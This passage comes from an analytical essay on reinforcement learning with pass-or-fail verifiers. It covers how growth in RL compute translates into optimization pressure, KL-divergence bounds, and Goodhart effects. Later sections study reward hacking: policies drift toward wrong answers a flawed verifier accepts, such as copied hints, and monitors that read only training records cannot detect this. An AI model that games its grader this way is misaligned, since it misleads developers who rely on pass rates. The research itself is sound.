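The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their capability scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The pattern is weaker in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

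In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning (RL). That is probably right, since better pretraining cannot explain much of it. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL compute. The reasoning models also wrote much longer chains of thought, so they used more compute to answer each question, and OpenAI may also have changed its fine-tuning data, its training algorithms and the variety of its tasks. The comparison also does not show how the models would have scored if OpenAI had used the same compute with another kind of grader.

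The comparison between o1 and o3 comes closest to testing the effect of RL compute, because both are reasoning models and o3 used about ten times as much RL compute. o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on Anthropic's index and 4.4 points higher on a similar index from Epoch AI (147.1 against 142.7). However, methods and data also improved between the two models by an unknown amount.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern across many models. Three of its four capability measures improved faster after reasoning models appeared, with reasoning models progressing about two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. We would expect this pattern if verifiers had caused the acceleration, but developers had also chosen to focus on those subjects for commercial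 and technical reasons.

The fourth measure, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, complicates this explanation. Models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and a computer can grade the results by measuring the programs' accuracy, but Epoch AI found no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under those limits. An acceleration could also have gone undetected because there was only about a year of earlier data. If the result is right, easy grading alone is not enough to make models improve faster at a subject.

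### Faster progress in pretraining

Pretraining has improved much faster since early 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. On that view, reinforcement learning depends on pretraining more than it replaces it.

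OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast.

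This kind of loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in the test data (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A fall of 0.022 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 means that it rose by about 17%.

These figures limit what Karpathy's account can explain. Much of the progress in 2025 may have come from longer reinforcement-learning runs, but since early 2026 pretraining has also improved rapidly. If the chess results apply to large models, better pretraining will also have increased the gain from each additional unit of RL compute.

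The loss figures do not clearly show that reinforcement learning took compute away from pretraining, either. Loss was already falling slowly before o1, and the METR analysis fits a single slow trend to 2022 through early 2026. If developers had diverted much compute in 2025, the decline might have slowed further. But they could have made up for the lost compute with better methods, so the data do not rule out a shift.

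The faster fall in loss since February also doesn't show that OpenAI used seven times as much compute for pretraining. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, and suggests that some future gains may come from simple changes, such as changing the amount of code in the training data. OpenAI's test data consist of code, so training on more code could lower this loss more than it improves the model at other work.

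### One cause among several

Runs of this size needed some form of automatic grading, since human graders would have been far too slow and expensive. This does not prove that they needed verifiers, because reward models and other language models can also grade answers without a person judging each one.

Verifiers were probably necessary for the long runs that developers made in 2025, given the reward models they had. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because it expected the policy to exploit them, and the experiments by Gao and colleagues make that expectation reasonable. Developers might have made long runs without verifiers by using stronger model graders or retraining reward models often, though at greater expense.

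Automatic grading was not enough on its own to cause the growth. Developers had answer keys and software tests years before the growth began, and models trained against the same verifier gained very different amounts in both the chess and the ScaleRL experiments. The best explanation of the timing is that pretrained models began to succeed often enough, and reason at enough length, for existing kinds of graders to become useful. Developers could then increase compute quickly because they had started with so little, while better algorithms and infrastructure kept longer runs stable.

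The evidence cannot show what share of the growth each cause produced, because several of the causes depend on one another. A cleaner test would compare two long runs with the same starting model, tasks, algorithm and compute, one using a verifier and the other a regularly retrained reward model. If the reward-model run kept improving for as long as the verifier run, the main advantage of verifiers would be avoiding the cost and delay of retraining. If it stopped improving much earlier, Karpathy's explanation would be considerably stronger.

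## Whether more compute means harder optimization of the grade

The formulas for overoptimization depend on the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, not on compute. If compute grows a hundredfold but the policy moves only slightly farther from the starting model, the extra compute is a weak reason to expect a worse Goodhart effect.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-n selection is the simplest case, because there is no training and the compute grows in proportion to n. Selection can make any one answer at most n times as likely as before, so the KL divergence grows no faster than the logarithm of n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula Gao and colleagues used for the exact divergence is really an upper limit, slightly tighter than ln n:

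KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 10 answers the limit is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for 1,000 answers it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore raises the limit by about 4.5 nats.

The true divergence can be far below this limit when many answers have the same score, as they do with a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Suppose a developer samples n answers and keeps a random accepted one, or a random rejected one if none is accepted. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for an easy prompt and a hard one.

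| Answers sampled | Limit for any grader | Verifier accepts 32% of answers | Verifier accepts 0.1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 nats | 1.02 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 1.14 nats | 3.71 nats |
| 100,000 | 10.51 nats | 1.14 nats | 6.91 nats |

Sampling 1,000 answers instead of 10 makes a large difference on the hard prompt but little on the easy one. Ten answers include an accepted one only 1% of the time on the hard prompt, compared with 98% on the easy prompt.

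### The distance to a perfect pass rate

The figures at the bottom of the last two columns also show how far, at minimum, training must move the policy to get a perfect score. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that the closest perfect policy is the starting model with its rejected answers removed and its accepted answers kept in their old proportions. If the verifier accepts a fraction p of the starting model's answers, this policy's KL divergence from the starting model is −ln p, which is 1.14 nats at 32%, 2.30 nats at 10% and 6.91 nats at 0.1%.

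Optimization pressure again grows with the logarithm of compute. If each attempt at a prompt has probability p of being accepted, a model needs an average of 1/p attempts to produce its first accepted answer. A prompt with one-tenth the chance of success therefore takes ten times as many attempts, but mastering it moves the policy only 2.3 nats farther.

A policy can also move more than it needs to. For any policy whose answers all pass:

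KL from the starting model = −ln p + KL from the starting model with its rejected answers removed

The last term measures changes in the relative proportions of accepted answers. These changes don't affect the reward, because the verifier gives all accepted answers the same score. For example, if the starting model's accepted answers are split evenly between two methods and the trained policy stops using one of them, the divergence rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

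Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the family of methods described earlier, converges to the closest perfect policy the model can represent. The proof assumes a finite set of answers and a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, so −ln p is a minimum for a real training run rather than a prediction.

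Further compute on a prompt adds no reward pressure once every rollout passes, but in practice the pressure fades gradually. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that training uses a limited number of rollouts per problem and never observes the true pass rate. At a true pass rate of 99%, a group of 16 rollouts still includes a failure about 15% of the time, and the group then still produces an update. But the policy must move at least 1.08 nats to raise a prompt's pass rate from 32% to 99%, so nearly all of the necessary movement has happened by then.

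A reward model has no such stopping point, because it can nearly always score one answer slightly above another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so doubling the length of a run moved the policy about four times as far in nats. A program that gives a graded score, such as the speed of a piece of code, likely has no stopping point either. The limit of −ln p applies to pass-or-fail grades, not to automatic grading in general.

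### What else a larger budget pays for

Much of the growth in RL compute can go to things that add little optimization pressure. If rollouts become five times as long, the same number of graded answers takes at least five times as much compute to generate, but the minimum distance to a perfect score still depends only on p. The measured KL divergence, the usual measure of pressure, may rise with length even if the push toward the reward is no stronger, because an answer's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.001 nats per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens contributes 2 nats and one of 20,000 tokens contributes 20.

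Larger models use more compute per token and may need to move less from their starting policy. If a larger model passes 60% of the time before training instead of 32%, the minimum distance falls from 1.14 to 0.51 nats. Gao and colleagues compared two policies, and the larger one had also moved less after the same number of updates. Better pretraining should lower the minimum in the same way, as long as developers keep the same tasks.

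Developers can also grade more answers in each update. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compared runs with batches of 768 and 2,048. The larger batch used about 2.7 times as many answers per update, but entropy, which measures how varied a policy's outputs are, fell at almost the same rate per update in both runs. This is evidence that the extra answers made each update more reliable without making it larger, though it is indirect because entropy is not KL divergence.

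When every rollout in a group fails, the compute used on that group produces no update. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compared 910 training runs across 13 combinations of model size and training method. In every combination, the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of problems or attempts did. A very large compute budget can therefore leave the model almost unchanged if most of it goes to failed attempts.

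Training on more varied tasks reduces the pressure on grader flaws that are specific to one task, but not on flaws in software that many tasks use. If a developer spreads a fixed number of rollouts over ten times as many prompts, each prompt gets a tenth as many, and the policy has less opportunity to adapt to the quirks of any one grader. If all the tasks share a flaw, such as an answer matcher that ignores part of the output, training on every one of them can reinforce the same behavior.

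### Repeated passes and harder prompts

Optimization pressure on the grade rises when developers spend compute on more updates from the same tasks. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a longer run meant more passes over a fixed set of about 52,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 2,048 answers, 16 per problem, so the longest run's 7,400 updates come to an average of about 18 passes. The number of passes varied widely between problems, because the run permanently dropped those the policy had nearly mastered and spent more of the later training on those that stayed difficult.

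That practice keeps the optimization pressure from fading. If the policy passes a prompt a tenth of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures 81% of the time. Replacing easy prompts with harder ones also raises the minimum distance. If every prompt starts with a 32% pass rate, the minimum is 1.14 nats per prompt. If half of them start at 0.1% instead, the average minimum rises to 4.0 nats.

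Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of optimization, since training directly increases it. For a verifier, that score is the pass rate. The pass rate flattens as it approaches its ceiling, so by this measure, too, a long run on a fixed set of problems adds less and less optimization pressure.

### Removing the KL penalty

Developers set the strength of a KL penalty with a number β, which multiplies the KL divergence. For a reward of 1 or 0, the policy with the best total satisfies a simple formula, derived in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image-generating models:

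log-odds of passing after training = log-odds before training + 1/β

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) derives a more general version that reduces to this one when training does not otherwise sharpen or flatten the starting model's probabilities.

With β = 1, the odds of passing can rise by a factor of e, or about 2.72. A pass rate of 32% can then rise only to 56%, and a pass rate of 0.1% only to 0.27%. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* treats β = 1 as an extreme test and gives 0.04 as a common value in RLVR. At 0.04, the odds can rise by a factor of about 70 billion, so even a prompt that starts at 0.1% can end above 99.99%.

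A penalty of this size therefore limits movement that does not raise the reward, but barely limits how strongly a policy favors accepted answers. Each nat of movement subtracts 0.04 points, and the reward can rise by at most 1 point, so a policy that has moved more than 25 nats has a lower total, reward minus penalty, than the starting model. Without the penalty, a policy can drift any distance among answers that the verifier scores equally.

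Several large training efforts have removed that limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* left out the penalty and cited reports on two other large-scale systems, Magistral and MiniMax-M1, as precedents. *DAPO* also trained without one. But ProRL, an earlier long-training project, kept a penalty through about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours.

Even where a penalty remains, it may not keep the policy near the original model. Some developers periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with the current policy, a step called a reference reset. If training converges before each reset, every round allows the log-odds to rise by another 1/β, so five rounds allow as much movement as a penalty one-fifth as strong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets in RLHF with a penalty that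 weakened on this schedule. The resets performed better, even though the two methods should in theory produce the same policies.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that resets weaken the connection to the original model. It describes runs where the penalty is too weak and the KL divergence keeps climbing, and it recommends a β of at least 0.001. By the calculation above, a β of 0.001 rules out only policies more than 1,000 nats away, so it would be a very loose limit in a pass-or-fail task.

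### How far RLVR has moved real models

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with only a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning reached accuracy on the new task similar to that of supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, but it changed the model's outputs less and preserved more of its other skills.

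They then compared four training methods on the science questions to find the cause. The two methods that learned from the model's own answers changed the model less than the two that used answers from elsewhere, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers. A model already gives some probability to its own answers, so reinforcing them changes it less than imitating unfamiliar text. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under several forms of supervised fine-tuning.

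These experiments used small models and compared training methods at a similar level of skill. They don't rule out that a long reinforcement-learning run moves a model farther than a short one.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team examined two 32-billion-parameter models after RLVR. At each token of the trained models' answers, the team compared the next-token probabilities of the trained and starting models. These probabilities were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for a model called SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for the model trained with *DAPO*. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at far more positions.

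These few changes had a large effect. The starting model solved 8% of the 2024 AIME problems. When the researchers replaced about 280 tokens in each of its answers, or 7.8%, with the *DAPO* model's choices, its accuracy rose above 44%, about the same as the *DAPO* model's own. Matching SimpleRL's smaller gain, to about 25%, took only 38 replacements. The *DAPO* model had changed more and improved more, as greater optimization pressure would produce, but the two runs also used different data and different limits on each update.

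Small changes at a few positions can add up to a large divergence. If each of those 280 positions contributed an illustrative 0.1 nats, the total would be 28 nats per answer, while raising the average pass rate from 8% to 45% requires only about 0.5 nats. The true total could be much lower, but this shows how a policy might move much farther than its higher score requires.

These results are difficult to compare with those from RLHF because the researchers measured KL divergence in different directions. Gao and colleagues averaged over the trained policy's answers, while Shenfeld and colleagues mainly averaged over the starting model's answers. If a model starts with an even split between two methods and ends up using one of them 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.64 nats in the direction Gao and colleagues used and 1.61 nats in the other. *ARMOR* (2026) found a similar difference in real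 training, where a stronger KL penalty sharply reduced the divergence it penalized but reduced the divergence in the opposite direction much more slowly.

*Sparse but Critical* used a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69 nats at any token. These results therefore cannot show whether a typical RLVR run moves a model farther than a typical RLHF run.

### When extra compute becomes extra pressure

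More compute means harder optimization of the grade when it is used for additional updates on prompts that the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails, or when the grader can always give a higher score. The connection is weak when the compute goes to longer answers, larger models or failed attempts.

If a developer has ten times as much compute as it used for a run of 1,000 updates, it could make the rollouts five times as long and the batches twice as large. That would use all the compute, assuming that compute per rollout rises in proportion to length, and the new run would still have 1,000 updates. The developer could instead run 10,000 updates with the original rollout length and batch size. With a reward model and no KL penalty, the quadratic pattern that Gao and colleagues found would then imply up to 100 times the KL divergence. With a pass-or-fail verifier and a fixed set of prompts,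 the policy would not need to move any further once it had mastered the prompts, and any later movement would be drift.

The disclosed runs suggest that developers have done some of both. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had far more updates than the Llama 2 chat models' runs, and its answers also became much longer during training. OpenAI has not published the number of updates, the rollout length or the KL divergence for the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that increase became optimization pressure.

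## When harder optimization makes a proxy fail

The universal claim about Goodhart effects is that, for any proxy that differs from the true objective, more optimization pressure always makes the outcome worse, whether a person, a reward model or a program assigns the grade. "Worse" can mean that the gap between the proxy and the true score widens, that the true score falls below an earlier peak, or that it falls below its level before training.

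Some imperfect proxies can do only limited harm. Suppose a verifier is always correct on 97% of a set of prompts and completely unreliable on the other 3%. The pass rate and the true score then differ by at most 3 percentage points under any policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves more generally that if the two scores never differ by more than ε, the policy with the highest proxy score falls short of the best possible true score by at most 2ε. The bound is 2ε because the proxy can underrate the best policy by ε and overrate the chosen one by ε. In this example the loss is at most 6 points, however hard the developers optimize.

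The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every policy, including those that only heavy optimization would reach. Suppose every prompt has one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and the starting model gives it once in 1,000 attempts. In tests on the starting model, the pass rate would exceed the true score by only 0.1 percentage points. But a policy that always gave that answer would have a pass rate of 100% and a true score of zero.

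### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimization can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal:

- **Regressional:** Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
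- **Extremal:** Optimization reaches unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. An instrument may measure ordinary winds well but read too low in a storm.
- **Causal:** Someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades does not improve their learning.
- **Adversarial:** Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a well-known story about colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

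Several kinds of Goodhart effect can occur together. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and they warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional kind of Goodhart effect "cannot be avoided", by which they mean only that the proxy and the goal diverge at high scores. The wording resembles the universal claim, but in their simplest model, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the expected value of the goal.

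### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's reward form a hackable pair, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy score while lowering the value to the owner.

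This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. Its average proxy reward is then 0.9, and its average true reward is 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic would raise the proxy reward to 1 but lower the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score.

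The result applies to language models because they sample their answers at random. Suppose that 50% of a policy's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40% are rejected. Another policy might have 45% correct, 20% wrong but accepted, and 35% rejected. The second policy has a higher pass rate, 65% instead of 60%, but gives fewer correct answers. This kind of change is possible whenever the verifier accepts even one wrong answer.

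However, training won't necessarily make a harmful change just because one is possible. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimization. They also prove that some useful unhackable pairs exist for any finite set of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive and ask instead whether the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse than the starting policy. The answer depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes.

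### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose that the true scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the grader adds an independent error with the same distribution. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true score of 2:

expected true score = proxy score × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of error) = 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

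Here, a high proxy score comes half from quality and half from luck. The best policy within a KL budget of K nats gains 2√K in proxy score and √K in true score.

| KL divergence | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 nats | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 nats | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The gap widens without limit, but the true score also keeps rising. An exact grader would give a true gain of √(2K), so the error removes about 29% of the possible gain at every level of optimization. Of the universal claim's three meanings, only the one about the gap is true in this case.

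The result changes if extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any proxy score while staying as close as desired to the starting model.

For example, suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy can raise its average proxy score by at least 10 points if 1% of its answers have errors above 1,000. The starting model gives such answers once in a billion attempts, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats because 99% of the policy's behavior is unchanged. With errors above 100,000, the same gain requires them in only 0.01% of answers, and the divergence falls to 0.002 nats. The true score barely changes because nearly all the answers stay the same.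 A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent the proxy score from rising without the true score. If the errors are normally distributed, extreme values are so rare that the same gain requires more divergence the larger the errors are.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selection, where a developer keeps only answers above some proxy score. If the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true score of the selected answers falls from its peak back to its original level as the threshold rises. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. With independent errors, the average never falls below its original level, because a better answer needs less upward error to pass the threshold and so is never less likely to be selected than a worse one.

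El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the tail of the discrepancy between a measure and the goal determines whether optimizing the measure eventually becomes useless or harmful to the goal.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out rarer and larger errors.

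A pass-or-fail grade cannot have this problem, because no answer can score above 1. The same is true of any grade with a fixed maximum.

### Errors that depend on the answer's quality

Light tails are not enough to make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true score is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The grader adds a normal error with variance 4 to answers with true scores between −1 and 1, and it grades all other answers exactly. The error averages zero at every true score.

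A developer who keeps only answers with proxy scores above 1 gets an average true score of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34. The average falls even though the grader's errors are unbiased and light-tailed, because excellent answers are so rare that most answers scoring above 3 are mediocre ones that the grader overrated.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit at very high thresholds as 0, but it is 1. Among the answers that the grader can overrate, those near 1 need a slightly smaller error in their favor to pass the threshold, and this difference becomes decisive at extreme thresholds. Their main point still holds, because the true score would rise without limit if the errors were independent. They suggest that the same kind of dependence explains why the true score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, even though public reward models appear to have light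 tails.

### A pass-or-fail grade at the ideal optimum

A verifier's errors also depend on the answer, since it accepts some wrong answers every time and rejects others every time. The effect of optimizing against it is easiest to calculate for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general form of that policy:

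new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Every accepted answer gets a reward of 1, so training multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and accepted wrong answers by the same factor. Their ratio stays the same as in the starting model.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are correct, 2% are errors the verifier accepts, and the rest are errors it rejects. As the penalty weakens, the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors stays at 15 to 1, so the share of correct answers rises toward 30/32, or 93.75%. On a harder prompt, where 0.01% of answers are correct and 0.1% are accepted errors, the ratio is 1 to 10, and the share of correct answers rises only toward 1/11, or about 9%.

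| Strength of penalty (β) | First prompt: correct | First prompt: accepted errors | Hard prompt: correct | Hard prompt: accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| 0.04 | 93.75% | 6.25% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

On both prompts, the gap widens with optimization and correctness never falls. But on the hard prompt, the pass rate approaches 100% even though ten of every eleven accepted answers are wrong. A developer who looked only at the pass rate could not tell the two prompts apart.

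The calculation assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If it rejects some, final correctness is still the share of correct answers among those it accepted from the starting model, which can be lower than the starting model's correctness. Suppose that 30 of the starting model's 100 answers are correct, but the verifier accepts only 4 of them and rejects the other 26 for their format. If it also accepts 16 incorrect answers, only 4 of the 20 accepted answers are correct, so correctness falls from 30% to 20%.

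At the ideal optimum for a single prompt, a pass-or-fail verifier pushes correctness below its starting level only if correct answers are less likely to pass than wrong ones. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count such a verifier as a reasonable proxy, since they require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under the starting policy.

Random errors do much less damage than consistent ones. Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, with a new random draw each time. No wrong answer is then reliably accepted, so a correct answer always has the higher expected reward. At β = 0.04, correctness rises above 99.9% on both prompts in the table. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with noisy verifiers and finds that, without a KL penalty, training ends with only correct answers if the verifier accepts them more often than wrong ones, and with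 only wrong answers if it accepts correct ones less often. In the first case, harder optimization improves the model even though the verifier is often mistaken.

### Why training can depart from the ideal

Actual training doesn't necessarily keep the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors fixed. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a policy that gives each possible outcome its own adjustable score and raises the average reward in very small steps. They derive how the ratio between two outcomes i and j changes:

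rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage. Two accepted answers have the same advantage, but the policy produces and therefore reinforces the more likely one more often, so its probability rises relative to the other's.

The table applies this rule to the same two prompts, assuming that each has one correct answer, one wrong answer that the grader accepts and one answer that it rejects. Training is also assumed to have no KL penalty and to continue until the pass rate reaches 99%.

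| Prompt | Before training | Ideal optimum | Gradient training at a 99% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% correct, 2% accepted errors | 93.75% correct, 6.25% accepted errors | 98.5% correct, 0.5% accepted errors |
| Hard | 0.01% correct, 0.1% accepted errors | 9.1% correct, 90.9% accepted errors | 0.04% correct, 99.0% accepted errors |

On the first prompt, training does better than the ideal optimum. Accepted errors become rarer than at the start, so the gap between the pass rate and correctness narrows from 2 points to half a point. This is a counterexample to even the weakest reading of the universal claim.

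On the hard prompt, correctness peaks at 0.18%, when accepted errors make up about half of all answers, and then declines. Once the pass rate exceeds about 99.9%, correctness is below its starting level of 0.01%. For this prompt, the universal claim is true in all three meanings. The prompts differ only in how often the starting model gave each kind of answer.

The rule applies to individual answers, not groups of answers. If the 30% were spread evenly over a hundred different correct answers, each would have a probability of 0.3%, and a single accepted error at 2% would become more likely relative to each of them. A simple trick that always takes the same form may have this advantage over a correct solution that the model can write in many ways.

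### How learning from correct answers can strengthen errors

A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can also make wrong answers that the verifier accepts more likely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when this increases the hacked share, q, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. They assumed very small training steps and a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer.

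Let s_G be the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of giving a correct answer. Let s_H and s_N be the corresponding directions for accepted errors and rejected answers. The hacked share grows if and only if:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. For example, training a model to write complete, well-formatted solutions might help it produce convincing errors more than it helps it solve problems. Leakage can also be negative, in which case the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors them over accepted errors.

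The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. It reflects how much accepted errors contribute to the update. If the directions stay the same, the term grows as errors make up a larger share of the accepted answers, which can raise that share further.

Correctness can rise even as the hacked share grows, because the pass rate is rising too. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 62%. If the hacked share rises from 10% to 12%, correctness rises from 54% to 54.6%. If the hacked share rises to 15% instead, correctness falls to 52.7%. Moya and colleagues prove that correctness falls exactly when the loss from the growing hacked share is larger than the gain from the rising pass rate.

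They tested this on a small policy that chose among 48 answers to each of eight prompts. The pass rate started at two-thirds in every run. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, the pass rate and correctness both rose throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. A small neural network gave the same pattern.

The rejected answers also mattered. Each run had a starting hacked share of 30% and a hack bias of 1.2. Moya and colleagues changed only the features of the rejected answers, which set the initial leakage at +1, −1 or −3. Correctness began to fall early at +1 and later at −1. At −3 it kept rising, and the formula implies that accepted errors at first became less common. The same verifier, with the same errors and starting pass rate, can therefore be harmful or harmless depending on how the model represents its answers.

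### A language model trained on a flawed verifier

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also included a twelve-digit hint with at least one mistake in the first ten digits and the correct last two, so a model that copied the hint would pass with a wrong answer.

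Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then trained it for 20 rounds with DeepSeek's group-based algorithm and no KL penalty. The pass rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed this pattern, as did five more that started from a different mixture.

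This is much worse than the ideal calculation, in which correctness would have risen to about 44% if every prompt had started with 30.5% correct answers and 39.1% accepted errors. Under the rule for separately adjustable answers, it would have been about 28%. Shared parameters probably explain much of the remaining difference, because copying a hint is the same simple behavior on every prompt, while a correct answer requires six different replacements. The optimizer and small-batch noise may also have contributed.

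Each run used only 320 training answers, so a severe Goodhart effect does not require a large training run. But the researchers had deliberately taught the model to copy hints, and it was already doing so in more than a third of its answers. Rarer errors take more attempts to appear, so a longer run can reinforce errors that might never occur in a shorter one. If an error that the grader accepts appears once in 100,000 answers, the 90-step run that produced Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with about 46,000 answers, would have had a 37% chance of containing it at least once. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would contain it about 53 times, even if reinforcement did not make it more common.

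### Why the verifier's record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot detect the errors a grader accepted from the training data alone, even with a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and updates. They also need some other information about correctness.

Suppose two training runs have the same verifier and the same random choices, but every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, not on whether they are right, so the two runs produce identical records. Any monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, and collecting more data from the same verifier does not help distinguish them.

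A similar argument shows that no fix is guaranteed to work. Swapping the labels "correct" and "accepted error" on every accepted answer again leaves the record unchanged, but an adjustment that reduces errors under the original labels reduces correct answers under the swapped ones.

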